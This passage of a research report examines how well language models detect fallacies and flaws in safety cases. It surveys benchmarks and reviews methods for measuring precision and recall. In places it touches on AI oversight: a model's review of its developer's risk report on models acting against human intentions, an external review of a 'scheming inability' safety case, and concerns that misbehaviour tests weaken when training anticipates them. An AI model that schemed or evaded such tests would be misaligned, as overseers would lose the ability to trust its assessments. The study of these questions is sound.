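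Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these cases, 307 (86%) included a reference to a source. The other 49 may point to gaps in the company's documentation. A reviewer could use the same kind of search to open the test report behind a claim before criticizing the claim. As Ikhwantri and colleagues note, a reference makes the evidence traceable but does not show that it is correct.

The team also trained a separate model on pairs from the generated cases to judge whether a piece of text supports a claim. It was 88% accurate on an independent auditor's records for the same device. But the test had at most 30 pairs, so each one changed the accuracy by more than three percentage points. The negative examples were also easy, because the team matched evidence with unrelated claims.

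The closest published example of a review by a recent model appears to be one that the AI company Anthropic asked its own model, Claude Mythos 5, to do. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. The report argues from numbered claims to a conclusion about risk, although it isn't a GSN safety case. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft report misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily concealed anything the company knew.

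Mythos 5 took 24 minutes. It pointed out that it had a conflict of interest as a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and judged the section it reviewed to be candid and largely faithful to the record. It then made three criticisms:

- One section was more reassuring than the full record justified.
- The section relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but this had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data.
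- Anthropic had removed all details of an incident that was among the most informative about the models' behaviour, when it could have published a less specific account.

The models in Yu and colleagues' experiment could not have made the criticism about the data mechanism, because the contradictory facts were in internal records. A review based only on the text might have included a question about whether the mechanism worked, like DeepSeek-R1's question about the testing logs. Mythos 5 could report that the mechanism had failed because it had access to the records.

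Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, given more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail. This suggests the criticisms were good, but it is the only check on them that The Next Web reports, and Anthropic also wrote the risk report and built the reviewer. A single review is also not enough to tell how often such a model raises false alarms or what it misses.

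The review mainly compared the text with the facts, so it is not a clear test of finding fallacies. A human critic of the same document focused more on its inferences. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objects that the document lists eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe and treats ruling them out as ruling out all others. In the GSN standard's terms, this is a problem of coverage, similar to the press example's assumption that the developers have identified all credible hazards.

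Another objection, from thezvi, is to the claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from misbehaviour that was widespread but unknown. thezvi argues that if such misbehaviour existed, Anthropic must have failed to detect it, and people are unlikely to have guarded against something they failed to detect. A reviewer can raise this objection from the claim's wording alone, without internal records.

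Both reviewers raised at least one common concern, that Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour become less trustworthy when developers know in advance what the tests will measure, because this can influence how they train the model. Mythos 5 could therefore question an inference as well as check facts, although Anthropic had not asked it to search the argument for fallacies.

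## How well models find faulty reasoning in other kinds of text

Researchers have measured the precision and recall of language models at finding faulty reasoning in Reddit comments, political debates, legal documents and scientific papers, but not in safety cases. The results suggest which mistakes a model might make when reviewing a safety case, but its precision and recall may be different.

### Detecting a fallacy and naming it

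Most fallacy tests use detection, classification, or both. In detection, a model decides whether an argument contains a fallacy. In classification, it names the type of fallacy in an argument that contains one. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), which describes a research competition using Reddit comments, gives the example of someone who dismisses every Honda because their own car and a friend's both broke down. A detector only has to label this argument fallacious, while a classifier has to choose "hasty generalization" from eight labels.

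Detection may be harder than classification, even though it has fewer possible answers, because a model also has to recognize sound arguments. For the detection task, Touché deliberately chose sound comments that resembled fallacies, such as a legitimate appeal to an authority. The official scores from Touché (2026) imply that the test had 115 fallacious arguments and 118 sound ones.

| Detection system | Recall | Precision | Sound arguments wrongly flagged |
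|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry (llm-court-01) | 78% | 82% | 17% |
| Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model | 65% | 78% | 18% |
| RoBERTa-large, a small model | 67% | 77% | 19% |
| Organizers' language model baseline | 77% | 49% | 77% |

The baseline's recall was almost as high as the winner's, but it flagged sound and fallacious arguments equally often, so its answers gave almost no information about which arguments were fallacious.

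The best classifier had an average F1 (a measure combining precision and recall) of 0.86, and the best detector had 0.81. The gap was wider in a competition on US presidential debates, where the best systems using only the transcripts scored 0.49 for classification and 0.34 for detection (Mancini, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of MM-ArgFallacy2025 on Multimodal Argumentative Fallacy Detection and Classification*). Fallacies are probably less common in a debate than in a test where half the arguments contain one, so a detector has more chances to raise a false alarm.

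Touché also ran a version of the competition in which the organizers supplied comments rewritten by someone who knew the correct labels, and scores were much higher, up to 0.96 for detection. The rewritten Honda comment, for instance, adds "That's all the proof anyone needs". Even a simple program that weighs individual words scored 0.88, so the rewriting evidently left clues in the word choice. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would find a fallacy in an engineer's own words.

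### Sound arguments that look like fallacies

Low false alarm rates can also mislead when the sound examples are too easy. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, argue that many tests reward models for recognizing a pattern of argument even if they don't judge whether the author used it properly. For example, a climate argument that cites a climatologist and one that cites a talk-show host both appeal to authority, but only the second is fallacious. A model that flags every appeal to authority will do well on a test that contains no legitimate ones.

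Two annotators searched 183 "sound" examples from four existing tests for legitimate uses of these patterns and found only three. Many of the others were bare opinions, off-topic remarks or arguments of a different kind. The team therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash write sound arguments that used the same patterns as fallacious comments. Three other annotators checked 72 of these arguments and judged 67 sound. The table shows how often each model wrongly reported a fallacy.

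| Model | Ordinary sound text | Sound arguments that use a fallacy's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small model trained on news comments | 16.6% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

The exact rates depend on the prompt, which here asked the models to name the fallacy, if any. When Singh and colleagues asked only whether a passage contained a fallacy, both Claude models flagged the ordinary text more often than the lookalikes. The rates might also change if the models reasoned in writing before answering, which none of them did.

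A second comparison gives better evidence that the models were reacting to patterns. For each fallacious comment, the team also generated an argument on the same topic that used a different pattern. ModernBERT gave these new arguments the fallacy label that matched their own pattern 85.9% of the time and the original comment's label 0.4% of the time. The three larger models showed the same tendency.

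This matters for safety cases because they contain many legitimate arguments that resemble fallacies. An engineer who cites a railway standard for a railway signal appeals to an appropriate authority. The van's settings check is also sound, although it resembles an argument from ignorance. A model could avoid some false alarms by first checking what separates the sound version of an argument from the fallacious one, such as whether the standard covers this kind of equipment.

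### Reasoning, theory and the wording of the prompt

More reasoning does not reliably make a model better at detecting fallacies. *Socrates or Smartypants* tested nine models on 502 fallacious posts from a Reddit forum for joke science questions, mixed with 502 sound sentences from ordinary web pages. The models missed almost none of the fallacies but wrongly flagged many of the sound sentences. DeepSeek V3 had the best F1, 0.934, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 14% of the sound sentences if it missed no fallacies. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking scored 0.863, which implies about 32% under the same assumption.

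According to the paper, reasoning models do worse because they overanalyse. For example, Claude 3.7 flagged the advice to start beginners on a flat board as too general. But the results are mixed. Extended thinking lowered Claude 3.7's score only from 0.873 to 0.863. The reasoning model o3-mini came third, and three models without this kind of reasoning (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5) were near the bottom. The models also differed in size and training, so the ranking cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

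Reasoning seemed to help more with classification. o3-mini did better than GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 did better than DeepSeek V3, and Claude 3.7 did better with extended thinking than without. The scoring added points for correct labels and subtracted them for wrong ones, which favoured models that listed few labels. o3-mini listed the fewest and came first. A safety case reviewer might likewise prefer one well-chosen objection to a list of every fallacy that could apply.

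A model may also overlook a fallacy when nobody asks it to look for one. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with Chinese dialogues in *Beyond Detection*. GPT-4 Turbo identified 94% of the fallacies when the researchers asked directly whether there was one. When it played a character in the conversation and then explained its decisions, it showed awareness of only 27%. The best model on this second task, DeepSeek R1, reached 53%. Every direct question was about a fallacious example, so the test did not measure false alarms. Still, the gap suggests that developers should not rely on a model to mention weak reasoning when they have only asked it to summarize or edit a safety case.

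Adding theory to the prompt did not help in the one direct test. Bytyqi and Hautli-Janisz (2025), in *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, gave three GPT models explanations based on pragma-dialectics, a theory that treats fallacies as violations of the rules for reasonable discussion. The models struggled to classify even textbook examples. Pasting the list of 33 safety-argument fallacies into a prompt might therefore do little, although that list is more practical than a general theory, so the result may not apply to it.

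The wording of the question can matter a lot. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) tested models on 150 fallacious and 150 sound arguments, mostly from Reddit. About 60% of the sound arguments contained phrases that often appear in fallacies, such as "experts say". In one prompt, Singh only asked whether the argument had a logical fallacy. In a more careful prompt, Singh briefly defined "valid" and "fallacy" and asked the model to choose between them.

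| Model | Recall | Precision | Sound arguments wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, careful prompt | 98.0% | 91.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple prompt | 98.7% | 64.6% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, careful prompt | 98.7% | 84.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, simple prompt | 100% | 57.5% | 74.0% |
| DeBERTa, ordinary training | 84.0% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| DeBERTa, with paired examples | 95.3% | 78.1% | 26.7% |

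The careful prompt removed most of the false alarms and hardly changed recall. This may be because the simple question implies there is something to find, whereas the careful prompt presents "valid" as an equally acceptable answer.

Singh was mainly trying to improve DeBERTa, a small model that needs training but no prompt. The extra training data was 703 pairs of arguments that were similar except for their logic. In one pair, both arguments start from the fact that a man has not eaten for 12 hours. One concludes that he is probably hungry, and the other that he must be a terrible guitar player. Training on these pairs reduced DeBERTa's false alarm rate from 64.0% to 26.7%.

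The small model is cheaper to run, and its results do not change with the prompt. That consistency across prompts matters less to a company building a safety case reviewer, because the company can choose the prompt, and both Llama models did better with the careful prompt. The training method could still be useful. Engineers could write pairs of examples that differ only in whether a claim about stopping distance cites test results or a test plan.

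### Which fallacies people and models miss

Circular reasoning appears to be one of the easier fallacies for models to recognize in short passages. *Large language models for logical fallacy detection* (Teo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families. The models did well on circular reasoning but struggled with categories that need more interpretation, such as equivocation (using one word in two senses).

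An extended version of *Socrates or Smartypants* gives more detailed figures. It measured how often models included the correct label in their answers, and its averages cover nine model configurations.

| Fallacy | Human-written examples | Generated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Begging the question (circular reasoning) | 60% of 7 examples | 96% of 20 |
| Fallacy of composition | 52% of 3 | 88% of 20 |
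| Quoting out of context | 12% of 32 | 4% of 20 |

The first two types have very few human-written examples, so those percentages are rough. The generated examples were probably easier because the researchers built each from a logical template for the fallacy. In the van's safety case, a model would also have to notice that the simulation supplied the pedestrians' positions, which is much less obvious than a sentence that repeats itself.

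A model has to know the original to recognize a quotation taken out of context. One joke in the test asks whether eating an apple a day will stop someone from getting a PhD, which makes sense only to a reader who knows the saying that an apple a day keeps the doctor away. Missing context in a safety case poses a similar problem, but the missing information may be in a private document instead of a well-known proverb.

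People also have weaknesses, sometimes different from those of models. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 people and three models rate the logical accuracy of news comments from 1 to 5. Some participants saw a label saying who had written the comments, and others saw none. People rated sound comments similarly whatever the label, so the table uses their overall average of 3.84.

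| Rater | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who saw no label | 3.84 | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| People told that a human wrote the comments | 3.84 | 3.35 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the lowest ratings to fallacious comments, but also to sound ones. The people without labels distinguished fallacious comments from sound ones better than any of the models did. These ratings cannot be converted into precision or recall, because neither the people nor the models had to decide whether to report a flaw.

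The label had a large effect on people but very little on models. Safety case reviewers normally know who wrote the case, so trust in a respected engineering team could make them too lenient. A model might help counter this, although the participants were members of the public judging strangers' comments, not professional assessors. People were also relatively lenient towards hasty generalizations, while the models were more lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. Safety cases are much more likely to generalize from too few tests than to argue that something is safe because it is natural.

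### Errors in long technical documents

Scientific papers are closer to safety cases than Reddit comments are, because they are long, technical and full of claims that depend on evidence. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a test with 83 papers containing 91 known errors. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%, or about 15 false alarms for every correct finding. Any finding outside the list of known errors counted as a false alarm, so the measured precision would be too low if the models found real errors that weren't listed.

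Recall has since improved. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 of the mathematics and computer science papers, with 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of these errors without the extra computation that Google's tool adds. The paper compares this result with the earlier 21.1%, but that figure covers a wider range of subjects and errors. Retraction notices for some of the papers may also have been in the newer model's training data. Higher recall does not show whether false alarms have become less common.

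Some researchers plant errors in papers so that they know what a model should find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Skepthical, a specialized review system, found 70.6% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 76.7% in machine learning papers. GPT-5.5, with a structured review procedure, found 61.3% in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. The weakest systems missed most errors even when they were blatant.

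The AI agent Claude Code was the best system at finding numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. It found 91.1% of them by writing and running short programs to check the numbers. The same approach would suit the calculation for the van's 3,000 trials.

Omissions were harder to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Combining the systems would probably also have increased false alarms, which the experiment did not measure.

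A legal citation that doesn't support the statement it is attached to is much like irrelevant evidence in a safety case. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could recognize such citations in the writing of lawyers and judges. The models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case. In the hardest examples, which cited the right case but the wrong passage, recall fell to 36.5–60.6% for court opinions and 51.5–82.7% for legal briefs. No model combined high recall on these examples with a low false alarm rate.

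The models often accepted a passage as evidence for a statement because both were about the same topic. A model making this mistake could accept a plan to test the van's stopping at full load as evidence that the van stops in time.

The prompt also affects how many errors models find in papers. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on manuscripts with 145 verified errors. Pixtral-Large reviewed the text both with and without the figures. When the prompt explicitly asked for verification, its detection rate rose from 14% to 25% in one of these conditions and from 18% to 25% in the other.

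### How far the results apply to safety cases

The best measurements of false alarms cover only a small part of what a safety case reviewer needs to find. Touché's competition and the tests by Singh and colleagues use the same eight types of fallacy, which include hasty generalization but not circular reasoning, irrelevant evidence or missing context. A model could do very well on these tests and still be poor at finding those three flaws.

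The passages are also short. A Reddit comment normally has its claim and reasons in the same paragraph, whereas a safety case may put a speed limit in one chapter and the test results that depend on it in another. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), OpenAIReview, a system that keeps a running summary as it reads a paper, found 10 to 18 percentage points more of the errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a model given a single direct request. For errors in mathematical symbols, recall rose only from 45.8% to 47.3%. The summary may help mainly when a model has to connect distant parts of a document, as it would in a safety case.

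Planted errors in papers may be easier to find than weak inferences. If a researcher changes a sample size in one section, the original number may remain in another, and a model can find the error from the contradiction. But the step from the van's dry-road tests to a claim about all roads doesn't contradict anything else in the safety case, so the model has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

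Most inference steps in a finished safety case are probably sound, whereas in some tests half the arguments are fallacious. A model with the same recall and false alarm rate on both would therefore have lower precision on the safety case.

Finding weak inferences in a safety case may also take more subject knowledge than finding them in everyday arguments. A reader can see that two broken Hondas prove little about the whole brand without knowing how the cars work, but a reviewer of a braking system may need to know how cameras behave in the dark and how a software update affects earlier tests. The results on scientific papers suggest that recent models can handle technical subjects at least to some degree. But papers are written for outside readers, while a safety case may depend on design documents and conventions that only people at the company know.

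## Measuring precision and recall when there is no agreed list of flaws

Precision and recall both require a reference list of the flaws that count as correct. Yu and colleagues reported neither measure because nobody has published such a list for the four cases they used. They attribute this gap to proprietary and security concerns. An incomplete list can understate a good reviewer's precision, because real flaws missing from the list are counted as false positives.

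### How to make a reference list

Researchers can have experts list a case's flaws before any model reviews it, they can insert flaws themselves, or they can have experts judge each finding after the review. Each method biases the results in a different way.

If experts write the list of flaws in advance, any real flaw they overlook will count as a false alarm when a model finds it, so measured precision will be too low. Recall will cover only the kinds of flaw that people notice, so it will be too high for a model that misses the same kinds as the experts.

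Even a long review may not produce a complete list. The six reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and noted their doubts. Reviewers with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance spotted more problems at this stage. When the team returned to these notes at the end, it found several significant points that the later, structured review had not developed. One was that the case treats a model as either able or unable to scheme, when the ability might be partial.

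The experts also have to agree on what the case is for. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion or more than 100 deaths. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, and they applied the stricter deployment standard. Reviewers who treated the same document as research might not have counted some of the missing safety analyses as flaws.

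Seeding flaws avoids most of these disputes because the researchers know what they inserted and where, but the measured recall then depends on which flaws they chose. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) tested a system built on GPT-4o with 33 flawed texts. The system found 86% to 91% of the flaws when the researchers had rewritten a passage badly, but only 45% when they had deleted something. Two thirds of the texts were rewrites, and overall recall was about 75%, but it would have been nearly 90% if the test had used only rewrites.

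Researchers can also favour their own tool without meaning to. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), rule-based checks found all 27 defects that the researchers had inserted into medical manuscripts, while a language model with a single general prompt found 11. The model found 5 of the 6 errors in naming reporting guidelines but only 1 of the 5 in code. It was reviewing prose, in which most of the code and bibliography errors were not visible. A test using safety cases would be unfair in the same way if researchers put a flaw in a test report but gave the model only the argument.

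Seeding flaws does little to measure precision. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model looked for one planted flaw in each of 24 medical prediction programs. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and those runs typically listed four problems each. One of the four can be checked against the planted flaw, but someone still has to judge whether the other three are correct. The same would be true of a real safety case, which would have flaws of its own besides the seeded ones.

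If experts judge the findings after the review, a model gets credit for real flaws that nobody had listed. This measures precision directly, but not recall. The experts may also be too generous, because a fluent criticism can seem convincing to someone who would not have thought of it, and an expert has to know the system well to tell that the problem it describes does not exist.

### One reviewer's scores under three lists

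The safety case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft, which Greenwell and colleagues studied in 2006, shows how much the choice of list matters. Reviewer A reported 15 fallacies in it and reviewer B 18. They agreed on a combined total of 29, so they had found 4 in common. The scores below follow from the 2006 paper's tallies but do not appear in it.

```
Reviewer B scored against A's list      Reviewer A scored against B's list
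  precision = 4/18 = 22%                  precision = 4/15 = 27%
  recall    = 4/15 = 27%                  recall    = 4/18 = 22%
```

After discussing the 14 findings that only B had raised, A accepted them. Against the combined list, B's precision is 100% and its recall is 62%. If B had been a language model and A the expert who wrote the reference list, those 14 findings would have counted as false alarms, and B would also have missed 11 flaws.

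The combined list is probably incomplete too, and the overlap between the reviewers gives a rough idea of how much is missing. Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second. Here, A's 15 findings are the marked fish, and B caught 4 of them, or 27%. If B found the same share of all the flaws, then B's 18 findings are 27% of the total, which would be about 68.

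```
estimated total = (A's findings × B's findings) / shared findings
                = (15 × 18) / 4
                ≈ 68
```

| Reference list for reviewer B | Flaws on the list | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A's findings | 15 | 22% | 27% |
| Combined list after discussion | 29 | 100% | 62% |
| Capture-recapture estimate | about 68 | 100% | 27% |

The last row assumes that all of B's findings are real flaws, as the two reviewers agreed. Its recall matches the first row because the method estimates B's overall recall from the share of A's list that B found.

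The estimate of 68 is very uncertain. A standard correction for small samples lowers it to about 60, with a 95% interval from roughly 25 to 94, the lower end of which is below the 29 flaws the reviewers had already found. The method also assumes that the two searches were independent and that every flaw was equally easy to find. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are obvious to everyone, because the reviewers' findings will overlap more, and too high if the reviewers specialize, because their findings will overlap less. Reviewer A had the stronger background in logic and found a greater variety of fallacies, so specialization may have inflated the estimate.

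Repetition is an even bigger problem. The tallies by type imply that all 4 shared findings were instances of one bad inference that recurs throughout the case. If that inference is counted only once, A has 12 findings and B has 4, with one in common. The formula then estimates 48 flaws instead of 68, and A and B found 15 between them. With one more match the estimate would be 24, and with no matches the formula would give no estimate. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that 29 is the full total, but it can't establish the actual total.

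### What researchers have measured on defeaters

The closest measurements to precision and recall on assurance cases come from studies of defeaters. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) describes an early test of a method called CoDefeater (2024). The CoDefeater researchers asked ChatGPT for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider, and assessors marked each defeater on a human-written list as a complete match, a partial match or no match. ChatGPT completely identified more than half of the listed defeaters.

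That figure measures recall for a model now long out of date, and it covers only doubts that people had already written down. CoDefeater also reports that the models it tested produced reasonable defeaters nobody had foreseen. A strict comparison with the human list would have counted each of these as a false alarm.

A small study with eight practitioners suggests that a model could often find valid flaws that are missing from a human list. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports that about 23% of the defeaters came only from people and about 30% only from the model. If both found the remaining 47%, the model's precision against the human list would be 61% (47 out of 77) and its recall 67% (47 out of 70). Most of the model's apparent false positives might be defeaters that the practitioners had not thought of.

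#### CERN's check of human-written defeaters

People have scored much higher on a similar task, though in easier conditions. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025), four engineers used public documents to write a case for the system that protects the collider from its own particle beams. The case had 506 elements, including 105 defeaters, of which the engineers considered 102 relevant. Three senior experts from CERN then reviewed the case.

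| Engineers' treatment of the defeater | CERN's judgement | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Listed as relevant | Relevant | 102 |
| Listed as relevant | Not relevant | 0 |
| Listed as irrelevant | Relevant | 2 |
| Written as a claim instead | Should be a defeater | 3 |
| Not in the case | Relevant | 1 |

From these counts, Viger and colleagues calculate a precision of 100% and a recall of 94% (102 out of 108). The precision figure means that people who knew the machine found no irrelevant defeaters among the 102. The recall figure is harder to trust because the CERN experts saw a detailed presentation of the case and received the sorted list of defeaters before they gave their views. Five of the six "missed" defeaters were already in the case in some form, so the experts contributed only one entirely new defeater. If they had written their own list first, they might have thought of many others.

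A finished case may also already answer a relevant defeater, so not every relevant defeater is a flaw in the case. One defeater was that damage to a signal loop could block the order to dump the beam. The case answers it with duplicate loops and a design that triggers a dump when the signal disappears. By the count after CERN's review, the public documents dealt at least partly with 94 of the 104 relevant defeaters on the original list. The other 10 were risks they left open or did not explore. A model that raised exactly these 104 defeaters against the finished case would have perfect precision by the study's definition, but only about 10% of its output would point to a gap.

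#### When the judges disagree

CERN's three experts gave a single joint verdict, but the two safety experts whose scores Rohlinger and colleagues reanalysed worked separately. Their agreement on the same machine-written defeaters was low, with kappa ranging from −0.02 to 0.44. A precision figure may not show this kind of disagreement.

If a defeater counts as correct only when its reason gets the top score of 2, precision on the 97 defeaters about the collider would be 67% by one expert's scores (65 defeaters) and 71% by the other's (69). These figures are close, but the published totals imply that only about 50 defeaters got a 2 from both experts.

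| Rule for counting a defeater as correct | Precision |
|---|---|
| Both experts give its reason a 2 | about 51% |
| The first expert does | 67% |
| The second expert does | 71% |
| At least one expert does | about 87% |

Scoring the quality of a reason is not quite the same as judging whether a flaw is real, so these figures are illustrations rather than the true precision of the model that wrote the defeaters. But they show that a study could report a precision anywhere from 51% to 87% for the same output, depending on how it handles disagreements.

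The same issue affects the automatic grader that Rohlinger and colleagues built. Its average F1 was 0.84 on 92 defeaters where the experts had mostly disagreed about what was wrong or why. A score that high is odd when there is no single right answer to predict.

The paper does not explain how it calculated 0.84, but that figure is the average of four results in a table of matches "against both raters". A separate table compares the same program with one expert at a time, where its F1 ranges from 0.43 to 0.69. The difference would make sense if the first table counts a prediction as correct when it matches either expert. Under that rule, if one expert gave a 1 and the other a 2, any answer except 0 would be correct.

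A simpler program in the same tables shows how easy that test is. Its precision is always the square of its recall, for example a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.80. This pattern arises when a program gives every item the same score, because precision is then the share of correct answers multiplied by itself.

| Program | Average F1, matching either expert | Average F1, matching one particular expert |
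|---|---|---|
| The grader with the headline result | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| The program that apparently gives one score to everything | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The grader scored the reasons 2 in 40 of the 42 cruise control defeaters in the test. Its kappa with each expert on what was wrong and why ranged from −0.09 to 0.34. Its F1 of 0.84 is therefore poor evidence that a program can replace expert judges or build a reference list without them.

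### NASA's objections, and a reply

Graydon and Lehman, of NASA's Langley Research Center, surveyed 14 works on using language models with assurance cases. Eight tested how well the models performed, and Graydon and Lehman conclude that none showed the models to be effective. Some tests asked a model about notation, such as whether a goal can have several others beneath it. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing them does not show that a model can judge an argument.

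Six works tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. Graydon and Lehman object that the examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models might have been repeating text they were trained on. The examples were also small academic cases that left out much of what real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman see no evidence in these tests of an ability that extends to full safety arguments in any field.

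The training-data objection is strongest when a model's output matches a published list. It is weaker when the model produces a defeater that nobody had published, because the model cannot have copied it, but someone then has to judge whether the defeater is any good. Yu and colleagues' later experiment does not resolve the objections about size and transfer, because it used four small, published cases. Models have improved greatly since the survey and there is still no suitable test of them, so the survey's conclusion does not show that current models cannot do the job.

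They also point out that many published defeaters are equipment failures, such as a loss of power, which an ordinary safety analysis should already cover. A model can list such failures from general knowledge of machines without following the argument, so a high match rate on these defeaters would be weak evidence that it can recognize circular reasoning or a generalization from too few tests.

Graydon and Lehman consider a method adequate if it works at least as well as the relevant alternatives, which include people working alone and people using a checklist of common defeaters. A checklist costs almost nothing, so if it helped reviewers as much as a language model did, there would be little reason to accept the model's risks.

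Nobody has shown that human review would meet that standard either. The two reviewers of real safety cases independently found only 8 of the 45 fallacies they later agreed on. The best human result, from the CERN study, came from experts who had already seen the answers they were checking. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, recalls preferring the "worse" of two safety reports and wondering why. He suggests that engineers must justify using AI in this work for now, but that those who don't use it may one day have to defend that choice.

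Poor performance by human reviewers would not make a model reliable. Graydon and Lehman point out that people would still have to supervise the model, which is a different task from reviewing and one they might do badly. But it would be unreasonable to require a model to match a perfect list of flaws when no human reviewer has done so. A fair test has to give people and models the same cases and score them by the same rules.

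### A study that would give usable figures

Researchers could start with 24 finished safety cases from several industries, including some hundreds of pages long. The cases should be confidential or newer than the models' training data, and reviewers should receive the cited evidence as well as the argument. A pilot could use public material, such as the 171 machine-written defeaters that Viger released with expert ratings, or the collection of assurance cases that Ikhwantri and Marijan published. A current model may have trained on either.

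In each safety case, engineers who had no part in building the model would choose 12 inference steps and write a sound and a flawed version of each. The flaws would be divided equally among circular reasoning, irrelevant evidence, unsupported generalization and missing context. Independent experts would have to confirm beforehand that each version was sound or flawed as intended. One copy of the case would contain the flawed versions of six steps and the sound versions of the other six, and a second copy would reverse them. Recall would be the share of flawed steps that a reviewer finds, and the sound steps would show how often the reviewer criticizes good reasoning that looks suspicious.

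With six seeded flaws per copy, each reviewing method would be tested on 144 flaws, or 36 of each kind. If a method found 70% of one kind, the margin of error on that figure would be about 15 percentage points.

```
margin ≈ 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of flaws)
       = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 36)
       ≈ 0.15
```

The real margin would be somewhat wider because flaws in the same case are not fully independent. Running the model again on the same cases would not narrow the margin much. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, all three runs on each program gave the same result, so the 72 runs provided only as much information as 24. The 95% interval for recall was 80% to 99%. Treating the runs as separate tests would have narrowed it to about 88% to 99%.

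The cases would be reviewed in four ways: by experts alone, by experts with a checklist of fallacies, by a model alone, and by experts with a model. The experts would get the same amount of time under each method, and nobody would see both copies of a case.

A separate panel of three experts would then judge every finding that did not match a seeded flaw. The researchers would put all the findings in one format to hide who wrote them. They could adapt the Defeater Cards of Gohar and colleagues, which also preserve the replies to a doubt, including arguments that reviewers rejected. The panel would score the location and the reason separately, since experts have agreed much more about where a problem is than about why it matters. The researchers would also mix in some criticisms known to be wrong. If the panel accepted many of these, it would be too generous, and the precision figures based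 on its judgments would need correcting.

The researchers would have to fix the counting rules before anyone saw the results. A repeated flaw would count once. A finding would match a seeded flaw only if it identified the right step and gave the right reason, so "more evidence is needed" would not count as detecting a circular argument. The researchers would report precision three times, for findings accepted by all three judges, by two, and by at least one.

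For flaws that were in the cases from the start, evaluators could pool every finding the panel accepted and calculate each method's recall on that list. These figures would probably be too high, because the list would omit any flaw that every method missed. Later records could supply some of the missing flaws. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) takes its known flaws for code reviewers from real operations instead of synthetic tasks. The equivalent for safety cases would be objections from regulators and faults that incidents exposed after the developer finished the case. Nobody would have chosen these flaws to suit a model, but they would include only problems that eventually came to light.

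Much of the work would be in the human reviews. The team that wrote the collider case recorded 4.5 working days for reviewing and checking its 506 elements. At that rate, two experts reviewing each of 24 cases would need 216 working days. If each case took four person-months, as the external review of Google DeepMind's case did, one round of reviews would take eight person-years. A first study could use six cases. Its 36 seeded flaws would be enough to estimate overall recall to within about 15 percentage points, but not to compare the four kinds of flaw.

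## False alarms: what they cost and how to reduce them

A false alarm wastes time because someone has to read the finding, go back to the safety case and work out why the criticism is wrong. The total time wasted depends mainly on how many sound inference steps the model checks.

### The cost in hours

In an invented example, a safety case has 300 inference steps, 15 flawed and 285 sound. A model finds 80% of the flawed steps and wrongly criticizes 10% of the sound ones. An expert needs 20 minutes to check each finding.

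```
true findings        = 0.80 × 15  = 12
false alarms         = 0.10 × 285 = 28.5
precision            = 12 / (12 + 28.5) ≈ 30%
time on false alarms = 28.5 × 20 minutes = 9.5 hours
```

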